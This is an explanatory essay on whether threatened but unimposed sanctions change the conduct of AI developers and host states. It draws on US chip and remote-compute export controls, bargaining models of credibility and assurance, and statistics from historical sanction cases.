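# Whether Threatened but Unimposed Sanctions Change the Behaviour of AI Developers and Host States

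## What a sanction threat is, and what can be withheld from AI developers and states

An economic sanction is a restriction on trade, finance, technology or market access that a government imposes on another state or a company because of its conduct. Governments sometimes threaten sanctions that they never impose. They may declare that a country is breaking a fishing agreement and mention a possible import ban, or tell a company that it could lose a supplier, and then do nothing more. Some of these threats change the target's behaviour. Others have no visible effect, and some targets openly refuse to comply.

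Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face threats of this kind. They train and run the largest AI models on specialised chips, and a few firms and governments can cut others off from those chips and the processing power they supply, known as compute. No international agreement on AI yet provides for an official finding that a state or a developer has broken its terms. The evidence on unimposed sanctions therefore comes mostly from older disputes over whaling, fishing, wildlife, ozone, aviation and trade, together with recent threats over chips, data centres and AI models.

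### The course of a threat

In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner defines economic coercion as a threat or act by one or more states, the sender, to disrupt economic exchange with another state, the target, unless the target gives in to an "articulated political demand". Companies do most AI development, so the target of an AI sanction can also be a company. AI sanctions often also involve a host state, on whose territory AI developers, data centres or makers of chips and chip equipment operate. A sender that wants a data centre in Malaysia to turn away a customer can press the operator or the Malaysian government.

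A threat that runs its full course begins with a rule, such as a catch limit or a ban on reselling chips. The sender then finds that the target has broken the rule. A formal finding that can lead to a sanction is called a certification of non-compliance. The sender next makes a demand, usually with a deadline. The target then concedes, or the sender either imposes the sanction or lets the threat lapse. A sanction is "unimposed" if it was not yet in force when the target acted, so a concession made the day before the deadline counts as a response to an unimposed sanction.

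Few real threats come with a clear rule, demand and deadline. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, issued a rule on data centres abroad that rent compute to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. According to *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, operators already renting out more than a set amount have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The threat to these operators has all three elements, but the warning to governments is much looser. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower standing in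 the export control system, and penalties for the firms involved. In its summary of the rule, BIS does not accuse any government of tolerating evasion or give any government a deadline.

Researchers disagree on how definite a statement must be to count as a threat. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014), which catalogues 1,412 cases, uses a wide definition. The sender need only declare that sanctions are possible and identify the offending behaviour, so a draft bill or an official's remark is enough. In a codebook for United Nations sanctions, the Graduate Institute in Geneva (2019) counts a threat only if it appears in a formal UN pronouncement or comes from an official in a position to bring the proposal to the UN. The wide definition includes remarks that no target took seriously, so it may make threats look less effective than they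 are, while the narrow one excludes most informal pressure.

Lapsed threats raise a similar problem, because senders rarely announce that they have given up. Morgan and colleagues close a case when they find no further mention of sanctions for a year, so a threat last mentioned on 15 April 2001 ends on 15 April 2002. The cut-off is arbitrary, though any data set needs one. Some senders also impose sanctions without threatening them first. According to *Just Do It* (2024), a study of Chinese economic sanctions, Beijing typically does not acknowledge that its measures are sanctions, so it cannot threaten them in advance; its announced measures over US arms sales to Taiwan are the exception.

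### Deterrence, coercion and denial

A sanction threat deters when a state or company that would have broken a rule refrains because it expects a penalty. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) judges that sanctions often have more potential to deter unwanted acts than to compel a government to reverse a policy. Deterrence is also the hardest effect to measure, because a breach that never happens can't be recorded. Morgan and colleagues point out that the United States in a sense threatens every country with sanctions should it sponsor terrorists or explode a nuclear device. They count a case under such a standing law only when a country violates it, because counting every law-abiding country as a success would vastly overstate what threats achieve.

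Coercion, in the narrower sense, begins when the sender objects to something the target is already doing. The sender offers to withhold or lift the sanction if the target changes its behaviour. A target that would rather concede than endure the sanction has reason to concede early. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) infers from bargaining models that most successful coercion should end with sanctions threatened but never imposed.

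Whether coercion worked depends on what was demanded, and Drezner has given two different accounts of the demand in one case. In 1991 the United States held back loan guarantees that Israel wanted for housing. In his 1999 book, Drezner wrote that the guarantees were worth $10 billion and that Washington demanded a freeze on new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the election of June 1992, and his successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to the freeze that August. In an interview, *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* (2024), Drezner put the sum at about $3 billion and said the demand was that Israel attend the Madrid peace conference. Shamir's government did attend, so on this account he gave in.

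Denial needs no demand, because its purpose is to keep something from the target whatever the target does. In the same interview, Drezner named two examples in which senders made "no real demand": the embargo through which NATO allies kept technology from the Soviet Union, and the US-led semiconductor controls on China. Without a demand, the target has no way to comply, so the chip controls should be judged by whether China obtained the chips or built its own, not by whether Beijing changed its policy. *Signal, constrain, and coerce*, a paper from the European foreign-policy think tank ECFR, makes the general point that each sanction should be judged against its own aim.

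Many chip controls are of this kind. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the think tank CSIS, gives their main purposes as cutting off China's access to advanced AI chips and preventing it from obtaining or making substitutes, while US firms keep selling it less advanced technology. None of these purposes is to get China to change a policy in exchange for lifting the controls.

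Denial and coercion also differ in timing. Coercion has to give the target time to concede, whereas advance notice of a denial measure lets the target stock up. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly trained a leading model of May 2024 on Nvidia chips that it had stockpiled before the controls of October 2022 took effect. BIS left almost no time for stockpiling with the data-centre rule, which became public on 16 November and took effect on the 19th (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Commerce used a procedure that let it skip prior notice and comment (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

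The same controls can be denial towards one country and coercion towards another. The December 2024 controls withheld chip-making equipment from China outright. They also exempted equipment exports from countries that adopted equivalent controls, and US officials told CSIS that this gave South Korea an incentive to join the existing arrangement with Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea could escape the restriction by adopting such controls, an option China did not have. The AI cases most useful for studying threats therefore tend to involve host states and intermediary firms, even where the restriction is ultimately aimed at China.

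### What can be withheld, and who controls it

Training a large AI model requires many advanced chips. US companies, especially Nvidia, lead in designing them. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory, and CSIS finds that three companies dominate its supply: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. The supply of chipmaking equipment is even more concentrated. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* identifies the Dutch company ASML as the only provider of the latest extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and Japan supplies other essential tools. The Netherlands and Japan both introduced licence requirements for such equipment in 2023.

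An ordinary export control stops goods at the sender's own border. The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to goods that foreign companies make abroad using US technology or machines. Samsung makes its memory chips with US equipment, so it needs a US licence to sell advanced ones to a Chinese customer. No US ally has an equivalent rule. In December 2024 BIS widened the US rule to cover chip-making machines that contain even one chip from a US-equipped factory, which in CSIS's reading could conceivably cover every such machine in the world. Washington expected companies in the United States and allied countries to comply, because they face serious legal and financial risk if they don't, but it did not expect Chinese firms inside China to do so.

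The Entity List restricts sales to particular customers rather than sales of particular products. Once BIS lists a foreign company or institution, suppliers need a licence to send it US-controlled technology. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* reports that on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to list Apex, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, along with several firms connected to Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company under US investigation. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) adds that officials will review licence applications under a "presumption of denial", which usually means refusal. Alibaba called the listing of Apex erroneous. *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that BIS had cited a risk of diversion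 without detailing any violation by Apex. If so, Apex received no demand that it could have met.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also postponed until 10 January 2027 a rule that would extend the list's restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). A suspended rule resembles a threat with a set date, but it can coerce only if those affected know what would keep it suspended.

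A company that cannot buy chips may still rent them from a data centre elsewhere. Cloud operators control this access, and host states can regulate the operators. For years, US controls did not cover renting. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that BIS had advised that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user. The rule of November 2026 now requires a licence for remote access above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a regulatory measure of chip power added up across a data centre or several linked ones. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. WilmerHale questions the rule's legal basis because BIS had itself pressed Congress for a statute on remote access, apparently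 believing it needed one.

Developers mainly control access to finished models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can close a customer's account, but it cannot recall the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once it has published them. The US government created an export control on weights in January 2025 but never enforced it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule removed that control and the foreign direct product rule attached to it. Some leverage remains through compute, because the new licence requirement also covers rented capacity that an operator uses to train or supply models for companies from the embargoed countries.

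Governments can also withhold finance, where the US Treasury matters more than Commerce. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control administers financial sanctions, and a separate Treasury programme, in force since January 2025, reviews American investment abroad in AI and semiconductors. Access to consumer markets is the most widely shared means of pressure, since every government decides what may be sold on its territory. Even a state that makes no chips can shut a foreign AI service out of a large population of paying users. A sender can also restrict market access for goods unrelated to computing, as the import restrictions in BIS's warning to host states could do.

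A sender cannot threaten to take away what it already withholds. If the target already cannot get advanced chips, the sender has to offer to restore access or find something else to cut off. This was part of the difficulty with the July 2026 threat against Chinese AI developers.

### What counts as a change in behaviour

A target can respond to a threat at four levels. Suppose a sender wants a host state to stop its data centres from serving a sanctioned company.

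1. **A statement.** A minister promises to act.
2. **A new rule.** The government adopts a law, permit or reporting duty.
3. **Changed conduct.** Data centres check their customers and turn the company away.
4. **A changed outcome.** The company actually has less compute.

Each level can occur without the next. If the company rents the same capacity in a neighbouring country, its conduct has changed but the outcome has not. Paper compliance is a new rule, promise or permit that satisfies the sender while the conduct it complained of continues. It can appear as a success in the statistics, because Morgan and colleagues close a case when the target has altered its behaviour "to the satisfaction of the sender", and a sender may have its own reasons to accept little. Using more than four levels would probably not help. When the same researchers had coders score results on a ten-point scale, one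 coder might give the sender an 8 where another gave a 4, although they generally agreed on which side had done better.

A change at any of the four levels does not by itself show that the threat caused it. That depends on what the target would have done without the threat. The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia's trade minister had said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. This is a change at the level of a statement, but he made it in the week before BIS published its rule, so the published warning cannot have prompted it. Private pressure, an expectation of what was coming, or purely domestic concerns might have. Other forms of pressure also make the cause harder to identify. Iraq in the 1990s was under some of the most costly sanctions in history, yet in Drezner's account it gave way to UN demands only when military threats accompanied them.

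Useful evidence includes plans that predate the threat, the behaviour of similar states or firms that nobody threatened, and records of how the target reached its decision. These records matter most when the threat was private. Drezner suspects that threats are most likely to work when the public never hears about them, because publicity makes it politically damaging for a government to back down. A private threat may therefore have caused a concession that appears unprompted.

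## How an unimposed sanction can change a decision, and what makes the threat believable

A threatened sanction has not yet taken anything from the target, so it can change the target's decision only by changing what the target expects to happen if it refuses and if it complies. Political scientists treat this as a bargaining problem, and its core is a simple calculation.

### The target's choice

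Suppose a sender demands that a host state close its data centres to a certain customer. Call *c* the cost of complying, which includes the lost business and the embarrassment of giving way. Call *s* the cost of the sanction. The host state has to estimate two probabilities: *p*, the chance that the sender imposes the sanction after a refusal, and *q*, the chance that the sender imposes it even after the host state complies. Refusing then costs *p* × *s* on average, while complying costs *c* plus *q* × *s*. The host state does better to concede when

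*c* < (*p* − *q*) × *s*

With *s* = 100, *c* = 40 and *p* = 0.6, the host state concedes if it puts *q* at 0.1, because the right-hand side is then 50, which is more than the cost of compliance. If it puts *q* at 0.3, the right-hand side falls to 30 and it resists, although the sanction is as large and as likely to follow resistance as before. The tipping point is *q* = 0.2. If *p* and *q* are equal, a sanction of any size gives the target no reason to comply, because the risk of being sanctioned is the same either way.

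*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) bases its account of economic power on the same comparison. A target accepts a demand only if refusing would leave it worse off, so the gap between the two outcomes limits what the sender can demand. With *q* at 0.1, the sender in the example could raise its demand only until compliance cost 50.

Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz, in *When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?* (2005), identify three reasons why threats fail. The target may not believe the threat (*p* is too low), the sanction may hurt less than compliance would (*s* is too small relative to *c*), or the target may expect the sanction whatever it does (*q* is too close to *p*). They also briefly mention targets that want to comply but can't. A government that can't find out who rents its data centres would be in that position.

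A mild sanction can strengthen a threat even if it would not make the target comply on its own. Suppose complying means a loss of 40 and no sanctions, while refusing brings a 30% chance of the full sanction, a loss of 100, and a 50% chance of a mild one, a loss of 30. The full sanction alone gives an expected loss of 30, which is less than the loss from complying. The mild sanction raises the total to 45, so the target complies. Hovi and colleagues show more generally that the more likely a lenient sanction is, the less likely a severe one has to be for the threat to work.

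This simple calculation assumes a single decision-maker who weighs average outcomes, but a cautious government might give way to avoid even a small risk of ruin. The calculation also has to use the harm that decision-makers themselves would suffer. Political elites can often pass the burden of sanctions on to the rest of the population, as Hovi and colleagues note, so *s* may be small for a ruler even when it is large for the country.

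### The sender's choice

The target's estimate of *p* depends on what it thinks the sender will do if the threat fails. At that point the sender can no longer get the concession by threat alone, and imposing the sanction is worthwhile only if the gain in leverage and reputation exceeds the sender's own losses. Suppose the sender values the concession at 100 and thinks that imposed sanctions have a 20% chance of extracting it, an expected gain of 20. If its own exporters and consumers would lose 30, carrying out the threat makes sense only if the benefit to the sender's reputation with other targets, or to its standing with voters, is worth more than 10.

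Hovi and colleagues explain the domestic part of this through "audience costs", the political damage a government suffers at home for letting a violation pass. In their model, the sender can do nothing, impose a lenient sanction that the target would endure, or impose a potent one that would make it yield. The sender prefers the potent sanction to doing nothing when the harm from the violation plus the audience cost of inaction exceeds the cost of sanctioning until the target yields. But if a lenient sanction would satisfy the public, it may be the sender's best choice. A target that foresees this breaks the rule and endures the sanction.

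A target doubts a threat that would plainly hurt the sender, because it can also estimate the sender's losses. Hovi and colleagues cite the American grain embargo against the Soviet Union as an extreme case. By one estimate, the Soviet Union lost $225 million through higher prices, while the United States lost $2.3 billion in exports. In the worked example, if the target learned of such losses, it might lower *p* from 0.6 to 0.4. With *q* still at 0.1, its expected penalty would then be only 30, and it would refuse.

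Money that a government spends before the deadline for its threatened sanctions has a different effect from losses it would suffer afterwards. Having already arranged to compensate its exporters is better evidence of its resolve than a speech, because a government that was bluffing would have less reason to pay.

### The selection effect

If targets reason in this way, those most open to pressure give in before any sanction starts, and the sender is left with the hardest cases. For example, a sender might threaten 100 targets, of which 60 concede at once. It imposes sanctions on the other 40, and 8 of these then give way. Threats and sanctions together have succeeded in 68% of cases, but a researcher who studies only the 40 imposed sanctions will report a success rate of 20%. Both figures are correct, but the 20% is a poor measure of how well it works to threaten sanctions and be ready to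 impose them.

Drezner argued in a 2003 article that scholars had underrated economic coercion because the catalogue most of them relied on contained very few cases that ended at the threat stage. Such cases are hard to find partly because the governments involved keep them secret. A target does not want others to know that it gave in, and a sender may want to spare an ally embarrassment or hide that it backed down.

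The 60 early concessions in the example depend on the sender's readiness to sanction the remaining 40. If the sender stopped imposing sanctions, later targets would lower their estimate of *p* and fewer would concede. The example therefore does not show that threatening sanctions is a better tool than imposing them.

The 20% success rate of imposed sanctions also depends on which targets the sender chooses to sanction. Hovi and colleagues point out that a calculating sender will sanction only the refusing targets it still expects to yield. If the sender in the example sanctioned only 20 of the 40 that refused, including all 8 that would yield, the success rate of imposed sanctions would double to 40% while the overall rate stayed at 68%. Selection can also begin before anyone makes a threat. Drezner notes that a sender may never voice a threat that it expects to fail, which would make threats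 look more effective than they are, whereas unrecorded deterrence has the opposite effect.

Some of the 60 might have changed course anyway. If 15 had planned to for their own reasons, the sender's policy changed behaviour in 53 cases.

### Why senders impose sanctions at all

In Drezner's account of the standard bargaining model, no sender has to impose a sanction if both sides have full information and the demand can be divided into concessions of any size. Sanctions disrupt trade that both sides value, so both have a reason to settle beforehand. A target concedes if it knows that the sender will act and that the sanction would hurt more than compliance. A sender does not make a threat it knows will fail, so every threat that is made succeeds.

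In practice, each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. A target that could not withstand the sanction for a month will claim that it can hold out for years, and a bluffing sender will sound as determined as one that means it. Smith (1995), in *The success and use of economic sanctions*, models a dispute over time in which the sender does not know how far the target is prepared to resist. In Drezner's summary, Smith expects sanctions to be short or never imposed. In Lacy and Niou's 2004 model, both sides are uncertain about each other. They too find that sanctions likely to succeed will do so when threatened, but also that senders must sometimes impose sanctions after a threat has failed, even though the target will probably not give way.

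Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, describe an earlier model by Morgan and Miers in which some targets are weak and would give in once sanctions began, while others are tough and would endure them. The sender cannot tell which is which. If every weak target conceded at once, the sender would know that any target still holding out was tough, and would not impose sanctions. But then a weak target could escape sanctions by holding out. So weak targets bluff some of the time, and the sender imposes sanctions some of the time to limit the bluffing.

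In the model, targets also doubt threats that would be costly for the sender to carry out. Suppose that half of all targets are weak, that the sender values the concession at 100, and that a lasting sanction would cost it 20 and a brief one 10. Weak targets then hold out 22% of the time. If the sender's costs double, they hold out half the time. Imposed sanctions also succeed more often when costs double, in 33% of cases instead of 18%, because more of the sanctioned targets are weak. However, Morgan and Kobayashi tested predictions of this kind on past cases and found no support for them, so the model is better evidence of how threats could work than of how they do work.

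Hovi and colleagues argue that an imposed sanction can work only if the target misjudged something when it was threatened and later corrected the mistake. In 1933 Britain threatened to act against Soviet imports unless Moscow called off the trial of six British citizens accused of sabotage, espionage and bribery. The trial went ahead, and two of the men went to prison. A week later Britain imposed a far-reaching embargo. By June the two governments were talking, and the prisoners were released soon after. The quick reversal suggests that Moscow had thought the threat was a bluff, though Hovi and colleagues concede that this is hard to prove.

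The white-minority government of Rhodesia expected that the sanctions imposed after it declared independence in 1965 would not last. They remained in place, and by 1976 the government was ready to accept majority rule within two years. Some historians attribute this more to guerrilla war and the loss of South African support.

Hovi and colleagues conclude from the model that a sender that intends to impose a sanction should say so plainly from the start. If it hides its resolve, the surprised target is more likely to yield after the sanction is imposed, but it is also more likely to break the rule in the first place, and the sanction then harms both sides.

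Factors other than private information can also lead governments to impose sanctions. In Drezner's model both sides are fully informed, and sanctions still occur if the demand is all-or-nothing and the two sides expect to clash again. A target may then refuse a demand it could otherwise accept, because conceding would leave it weaker in the next dispute. A government in a technological race might fear this. Other scholars think that when governments impose sanctions they expect to fail, they do so to satisfy the public or an interest group at home. Felbermayr and Morgan (2024) think there is still no convincing answer to the basic question of why governments use sanctions.

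### Triggers and deadlines

A sender can make its threat more believable by limiting its own discretion. If a law requires a sanction after a finding of non-compliance, the target no longer has to guess whether a president will impose it. Clear procedures help even when the final decision is discretionary. The US procedures on trade, labour standards and the environment that Drezner studied make the official threat a recognisable step, so a target can at least distinguish a warning from a complaint.

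An automatic trigger prevents officials from bargaining, for example by offering a delay in return for a partial concession. It also forces them to act even when the sanction would hurt an ally or a domestic industry. They may respond by avoiding the finding that triggers the sanction. Suppose officials make a finding after 60% of violations and the sanction always follows. Then *p*, the probability that a violation leads to a sanction, is 0.6. If officials begin to fear the consequences and make a finding after only 30% of violations, *p* falls to 0.3. A discretionary rule would give a higher *p*, 0.4, if officials made a finding after 80% of violations and imposed the sanction in half of those cases.

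A deadline also forces a decision, because when the date arrives the sender must either act or visibly fail to act. The looser US warning to host governments has no deadline, so nothing will show when it has lapsed.

However, a threat becomes less believable when its deadline passes without action, and if this happens every year, the target can learn to expect no sanction. *Reputations in Economic Coercion* (Kleinberg, 2008) describes the yearly renewal of China's most-favoured-nation status, which gave Chinese goods normal terms of trade in the United States. After the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, American critics of Beijing used each renewal to demand better treatment of dissidents. China refused to yield, but the United States renewed the status every time, and in 1994 President Clinton committed to renewing it unconditionally.

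Advance notice also lets the target reduce *s* through stockpiling, smuggling and new suppliers. Hovi and colleagues add that some governments deliberately break a rule until they face a credible threat of potent sanctions, because they gain from the violation in the meantime. If the deadline is distant, such a government knows how long it can safely continue.

### Lobbies on both sides

Each year's debate over renewing China's trade status showed Beijing how divided the United States was. Human rights activists, conservative anti-communists and protectionists wanted to use the renewal as leverage. Corporations lobbied to keep the status, and the United States-China Business Council estimated that ending it could eliminate 100,000 American jobs. Clinton had promised to put employment first. In Kleinberg's account, business won every year. A target that can follow such debates in the sender's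 press can estimate *p* from them at least as well as from official statements.

Lobbies that would gain from a sanction make the threat more believable, but they can also make the promise of relief less believable. A domestic producer who wants a competitor shut out will press for the sanction if the target refuses and look for reasons to keep it if the target complies. This lobbying raises both the probability of a sanction after refusal (*p*) and the probability of one after compliance (*q*), so the difference between them may not change.

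The people a sanction would hurt within the target country may not be those whose conduct the sender wants to change. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) compares threats to firms with threats to their government. It opens with the example of advanced chip-making machines exported to China. Washington could try to stop these exports by pressing the manufacturer, ASML, or by pressing the Dutch government to control the company's exports.

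Threatening a government can work where threatening firms would not, because the government also weighs losses to industries that have done nothing the sender objects to. Suppose that one such industry in a small country would lose 80 if the sender cut off its supplies. A second industry would lose only 10 and earns 40 from the conduct the sender objects to. If the sender threatens firms, and the sanction is certain if they refuse and ruled out if they comply, the second industry prefers to lose the 10 and carry on. If the sender threatens the government with a cut-off for the whole country, the government compares a loss of 90 with one of 40 and has reason to make the second industry stop.

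Threatening firms rather than their government also has an advantage when the sender wants them to give up a technology that becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. Each firm that gives in considers only its own loss, but its departure makes the technology less attractive to the rest, so the sender can demand more of them. A government would consider the loss to the whole industry and resist harder. Clayton and colleagues find that threatening firms works better when the benefit of shared adoption is large, and that threatening the government works better when the sender has a great deal to lose from the technology's use. Their model is only illustrative, and its assumptions favour the sender. The target's government does nothing to protect its firms in advance, and the sender can always sell its goods at the world price, so it loses no sales by carrying out the threat.

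### Public commitments and past bluffs

When a sender threatens sanctions publicly, critics at home can hold it to the threat. In the terms of the model by Hovi and colleagues, this raises the audience cost of doing nothing, and a target that understands the sender's politics should raise *p*, its estimate of the probability that the sanction will be imposed.

But publicity also makes it harder for the target to concede. Hovi and colleagues note that sanctions may arouse patriotism and strengthen support for a regime. If publicity raises *p* from 0.6 to 0.7 in the worked example, with *q* at 0.1, the expected penalty of refusal grows from 50 to 60. If it also raises *c* from 40 to 65, a target that would have conceded to a private threat now refuses. The sender also cannot be sure what its own public will demand, since a token sanction may be enough to quiet the critics.

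Past conduct is also evidence about *p*. Kleinberg argues that later targets can judge a state's next threat by its record of carrying out earlier ones. She recounts that by 1996 a prominent economist could describe a worldwide assumption that the United States was unwilling to back up its interests, and she treats the China episode as the kind of vacillation that weakens future threats. Based on her tests, she advises potential sanctioners to consider their reputations. A sender that accepts this advice has a reason to impose a sanction even when it isn't worthwhile in the case at hand, because other targets will see whether it follows through.

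A sender's record can be hard to interpret. If a sender drops a threat because the target gave in privately, outsiders may mistake the threat for a bluff. A sender that backed down over human rights might still stand firm over military technology, where it has more at stake. Kleinberg therefore examines a sender's general record, its history with the particular target and its record on similar issues. When a new administration takes office, the target must also decide whether to treat it as the same sender.

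### Partners who would fill the gap

Even a believable threat may be too weak if someone else will sell the target what the sender withholds. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union often did this for countries at odds with the United States. The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* calls such a helper a "black knight" and suggests that sanctions succeeded more often after the Soviet Union collapsed. Buyers can also weaken sanctions. According to Clayton and colleagues, recent sanctions on Russian oil and gas exports have been less effective because China and India buy so much of both.

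During the Suez crisis, speculators were attacking the pound, and the United States threatened to stop supporting British reserves. Britain had no other source of support, and Clayton and colleagues attribute its agreement to withdraw its troops from the canal to the risk of a currency crisis. Similarly, a threat to withhold chip-making machines works only as long as China cannot buy or build close substitutes.

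A rival supplier can reduce both *p* and *s*. If foreign competitors would take over the sender's lost sales, perhaps permanently, the sender's companies will fight the sanction, and the target knows this. The sender can try to solve this by bringing the other suppliers into the threat, but they must all agree on the demand and, later, on whether the target has met it. A large coalition can therefore be slower to make a threat and less able to promise relief.

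A threat can still work when the target has an alternative, because the substitute may cost more, arrive late or perform worse. In that case, *s* is the difference between the two supplies. A factory that will open in three years does little for a target facing a deadline next month. Over a longer period, however, Clayton and colleagues show that targets which expect threats will move production home and change their trade in advance, so each threat may reduce the power of later ones. Offers of aid have a weaker effect of this kind, because they improve what the target gets by complying and leave the consequences of refusal unchanged.

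### Assurance

The conditions discussed so far mainly affect *p* or *s*. Assurance concerns *q*, the target's fear that it will suffer the sanction even if it does as the sender asks. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that scholars have neglected assurance, and they trace its credibility to the sender's power and its reputation for restraint. Power can make an assurance less credible, because a sender that can punish with little harm to itself can also return later with another demand.

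Pauly, in *The Art of Coercion* (2025), calls the resulting problem the "assurance dilemma", in which assurances not to punish become less credible as threats become more credible. In the worked example, a sender might raise *p* from 0.6 to 0.8 by drafting the sanction order, rallying its legislature and denouncing the target as an enemy. If these steps also convince the target that the sanction is coming anyway, raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.45, the expected penalty for refusing rather than complying drops from 50 to 35 and the sender loses the concession. Pauly finds that strong states prevail only about a third of the time, and argues that coercion often fails because targets fear punishment even if they comply.

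Libya's dispute with the UN Security Council in the 1990s shows how a sender can supply a missing assurance that compliance will bring relief from sanctions. The United States and Britain demanded that Libya hand over two Libyan suspects in the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie, and the Council imposed sanctions in 1992 when Libya refused. By one account that Hovi and colleagues cite, the Libyans believed that Washington really wanted to overthrow Muammar Qaddafi and would block the lifting of sanctions even if Libya complied. The fear was reasonable, because any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a decision to lift sanctions. The Council later passed a resolution stating that it would suspend the sanctions once Libya surrendered the suspects. A compromise followed, under which the two men stood trial in the Netherlands.

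Strong assurances carry risks for the sender. A sender that advertises how quickly it will lift a sanction may seem anxious to avoid imposing one, which lowers *p*. It may also have to grant relief for a new law or a promise before it can tell whether conduct has changed, and it loses much of its leverage when it lifts the sanction. The Council limited this risk by suspending its measures when the suspects arrived for trial and lifting them permanently only in 2003. The United States kept its own sanctions on Libya after the UN suspension, so compliance brought Libya only part of the relief it might have wanted.

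## What statistics on past sanction threats show

If the targets most open to pressure give in early, concessions should be more common in cases that end with a threat than in cases where sanctions are imposed. To test this in 2003, Drezner needed more threats than the standard catalogue contained. Only five of the 116 cases compiled by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott had ended at the threat stage. The compilers rated four of those five as complete successes, but put the success rate for the whole catalogue at 34%.

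Russia's record in the 1990s suggests that a list of imposed sanctions can leave out many relevant cases. One list from the Institute for International Economics contained five cases in which Russia had imposed sanctions, with a success rate of 40%. Drezner included threats over the same years and counted 39 cases, with a success rate of 59%.

### Threats under US law

Threats over security are often secret, so Drezner studied areas where US procedures put the threat on record. Other researchers had already collected 86 cases over trade barriers, 33 over labour standards in developing countries and 76 over environmental protection, the earliest from the mid-1970s. In the trade and environmental cases, a new law counted as a success only if the target also enforced it. A labour case counted as a success only if the US State Department and non-governmental organisations reported a significant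 change in the target's behaviour. Under these definitions, much of the compliance that existed only on paper did not count as success.

The United States threatened sanctions but never imposed them in 135 of the 195 cases, and 90 of those threats (67%) succeeded. It imposed sanctions in the other 60 cases, and 25 of those (42%) succeeded. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The gap was widest in labour disputes, where 58% of unimposed threats succeeded and none of the seven imposed sanctions did.

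However, the 67% overstates the chance that a threat will work, because it leaves out every threat that failed and led to a sanction. A sender that imposed sanctions after every refusal would have a success rate of 100% among its unimposed sanctions, even if only one target in ten conceded. Of all 195 threats, 90 led to early concessions, so the estimated chance that a threat will work is 46%.

The same correction removes most of the difference between the three fields. Of the environmental threats that never led to sanctions, 92% succeeded, a far higher share than in labour disputes. But early concessions followed 46% of all threats in environmental disputes, 45% in labour disputes and 47% in trade disputes. The fields differed in how the United States responded when it did not get a real concession. It imposed sanctions in 38 of 41 such environmental cases, but in only 7 of 18 labour cases.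 The 92% figure is therefore high mainly because Washington rarely dropped an environmental threat.

This fits poorly with the theory that credibility drives early concessions. If targets had understood how often the United States carried out its environmental threats, more of them should have conceded in advance than in labour disputes. But the demands and the countries also differed, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Some targets may also have misjudged the threat. Elizabeth DeSombre, who collected the environmental cases, found that many targets conceded within days of a sanction, once they realised that the United States was not bluffing. That fits Hovi and colleagues' argument that an imposed sanction works when the target has misjudged the threat. In these figures, such cases count as failures of the threat, even though the sanction had hardly begun to hurt.

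Some scholars object that disputes over fishing nets or workers' rights reveal little about disputes over security, where the stakes are higher and governments may use force. Drezner replies that most cases in the standard catalogue also involved "modest changes" in policy, and that at least six earlier statistical studies did not find that military threats helped sanctions succeed. He adds that higher stakes would lower the success rates of both threats and imposed sanctions, without changing which works more often. This is a reasonable defence of his comparison, but it also means that the 46% success rate may be too high for disputes over security. Governments often justify controls on AI chips on security grounds, so threats over chips may succeed less often.

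### The TIES data set

The broadest evidence in these studies comes from Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), a catalogue of 1,412 cases by Morgan and colleagues. The researchers searched news archives for terms such as "embargo" and "asset freeze", wrote a summary of each dispute and had coders classify it. They included disputes with any sender and on any subject. Sanctions were imposed in 845 cases, and the other 567 went no further than a threat. The United States was the main sender in 48% of cases, and 672 cases concerned only trade.

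The success rate depends heavily on what counts as a success and on how researchers treat the 388 cases that were still running or whose outcome they could not establish. The team tried three definitions, which cover threats and imposed sanctions together:

| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The target gives in, fully or partly | 384 | 27% | 38% |
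| The target gives in, or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| Coders judge that the sender achieved more of its goals than the target did | 454 | 32% | 44% |

The same records can therefore support a success rate of 27% or 56%. The higher figure overstates how often senders got what they asked for, because it counts settlements, in which the sender usually gave something up too.

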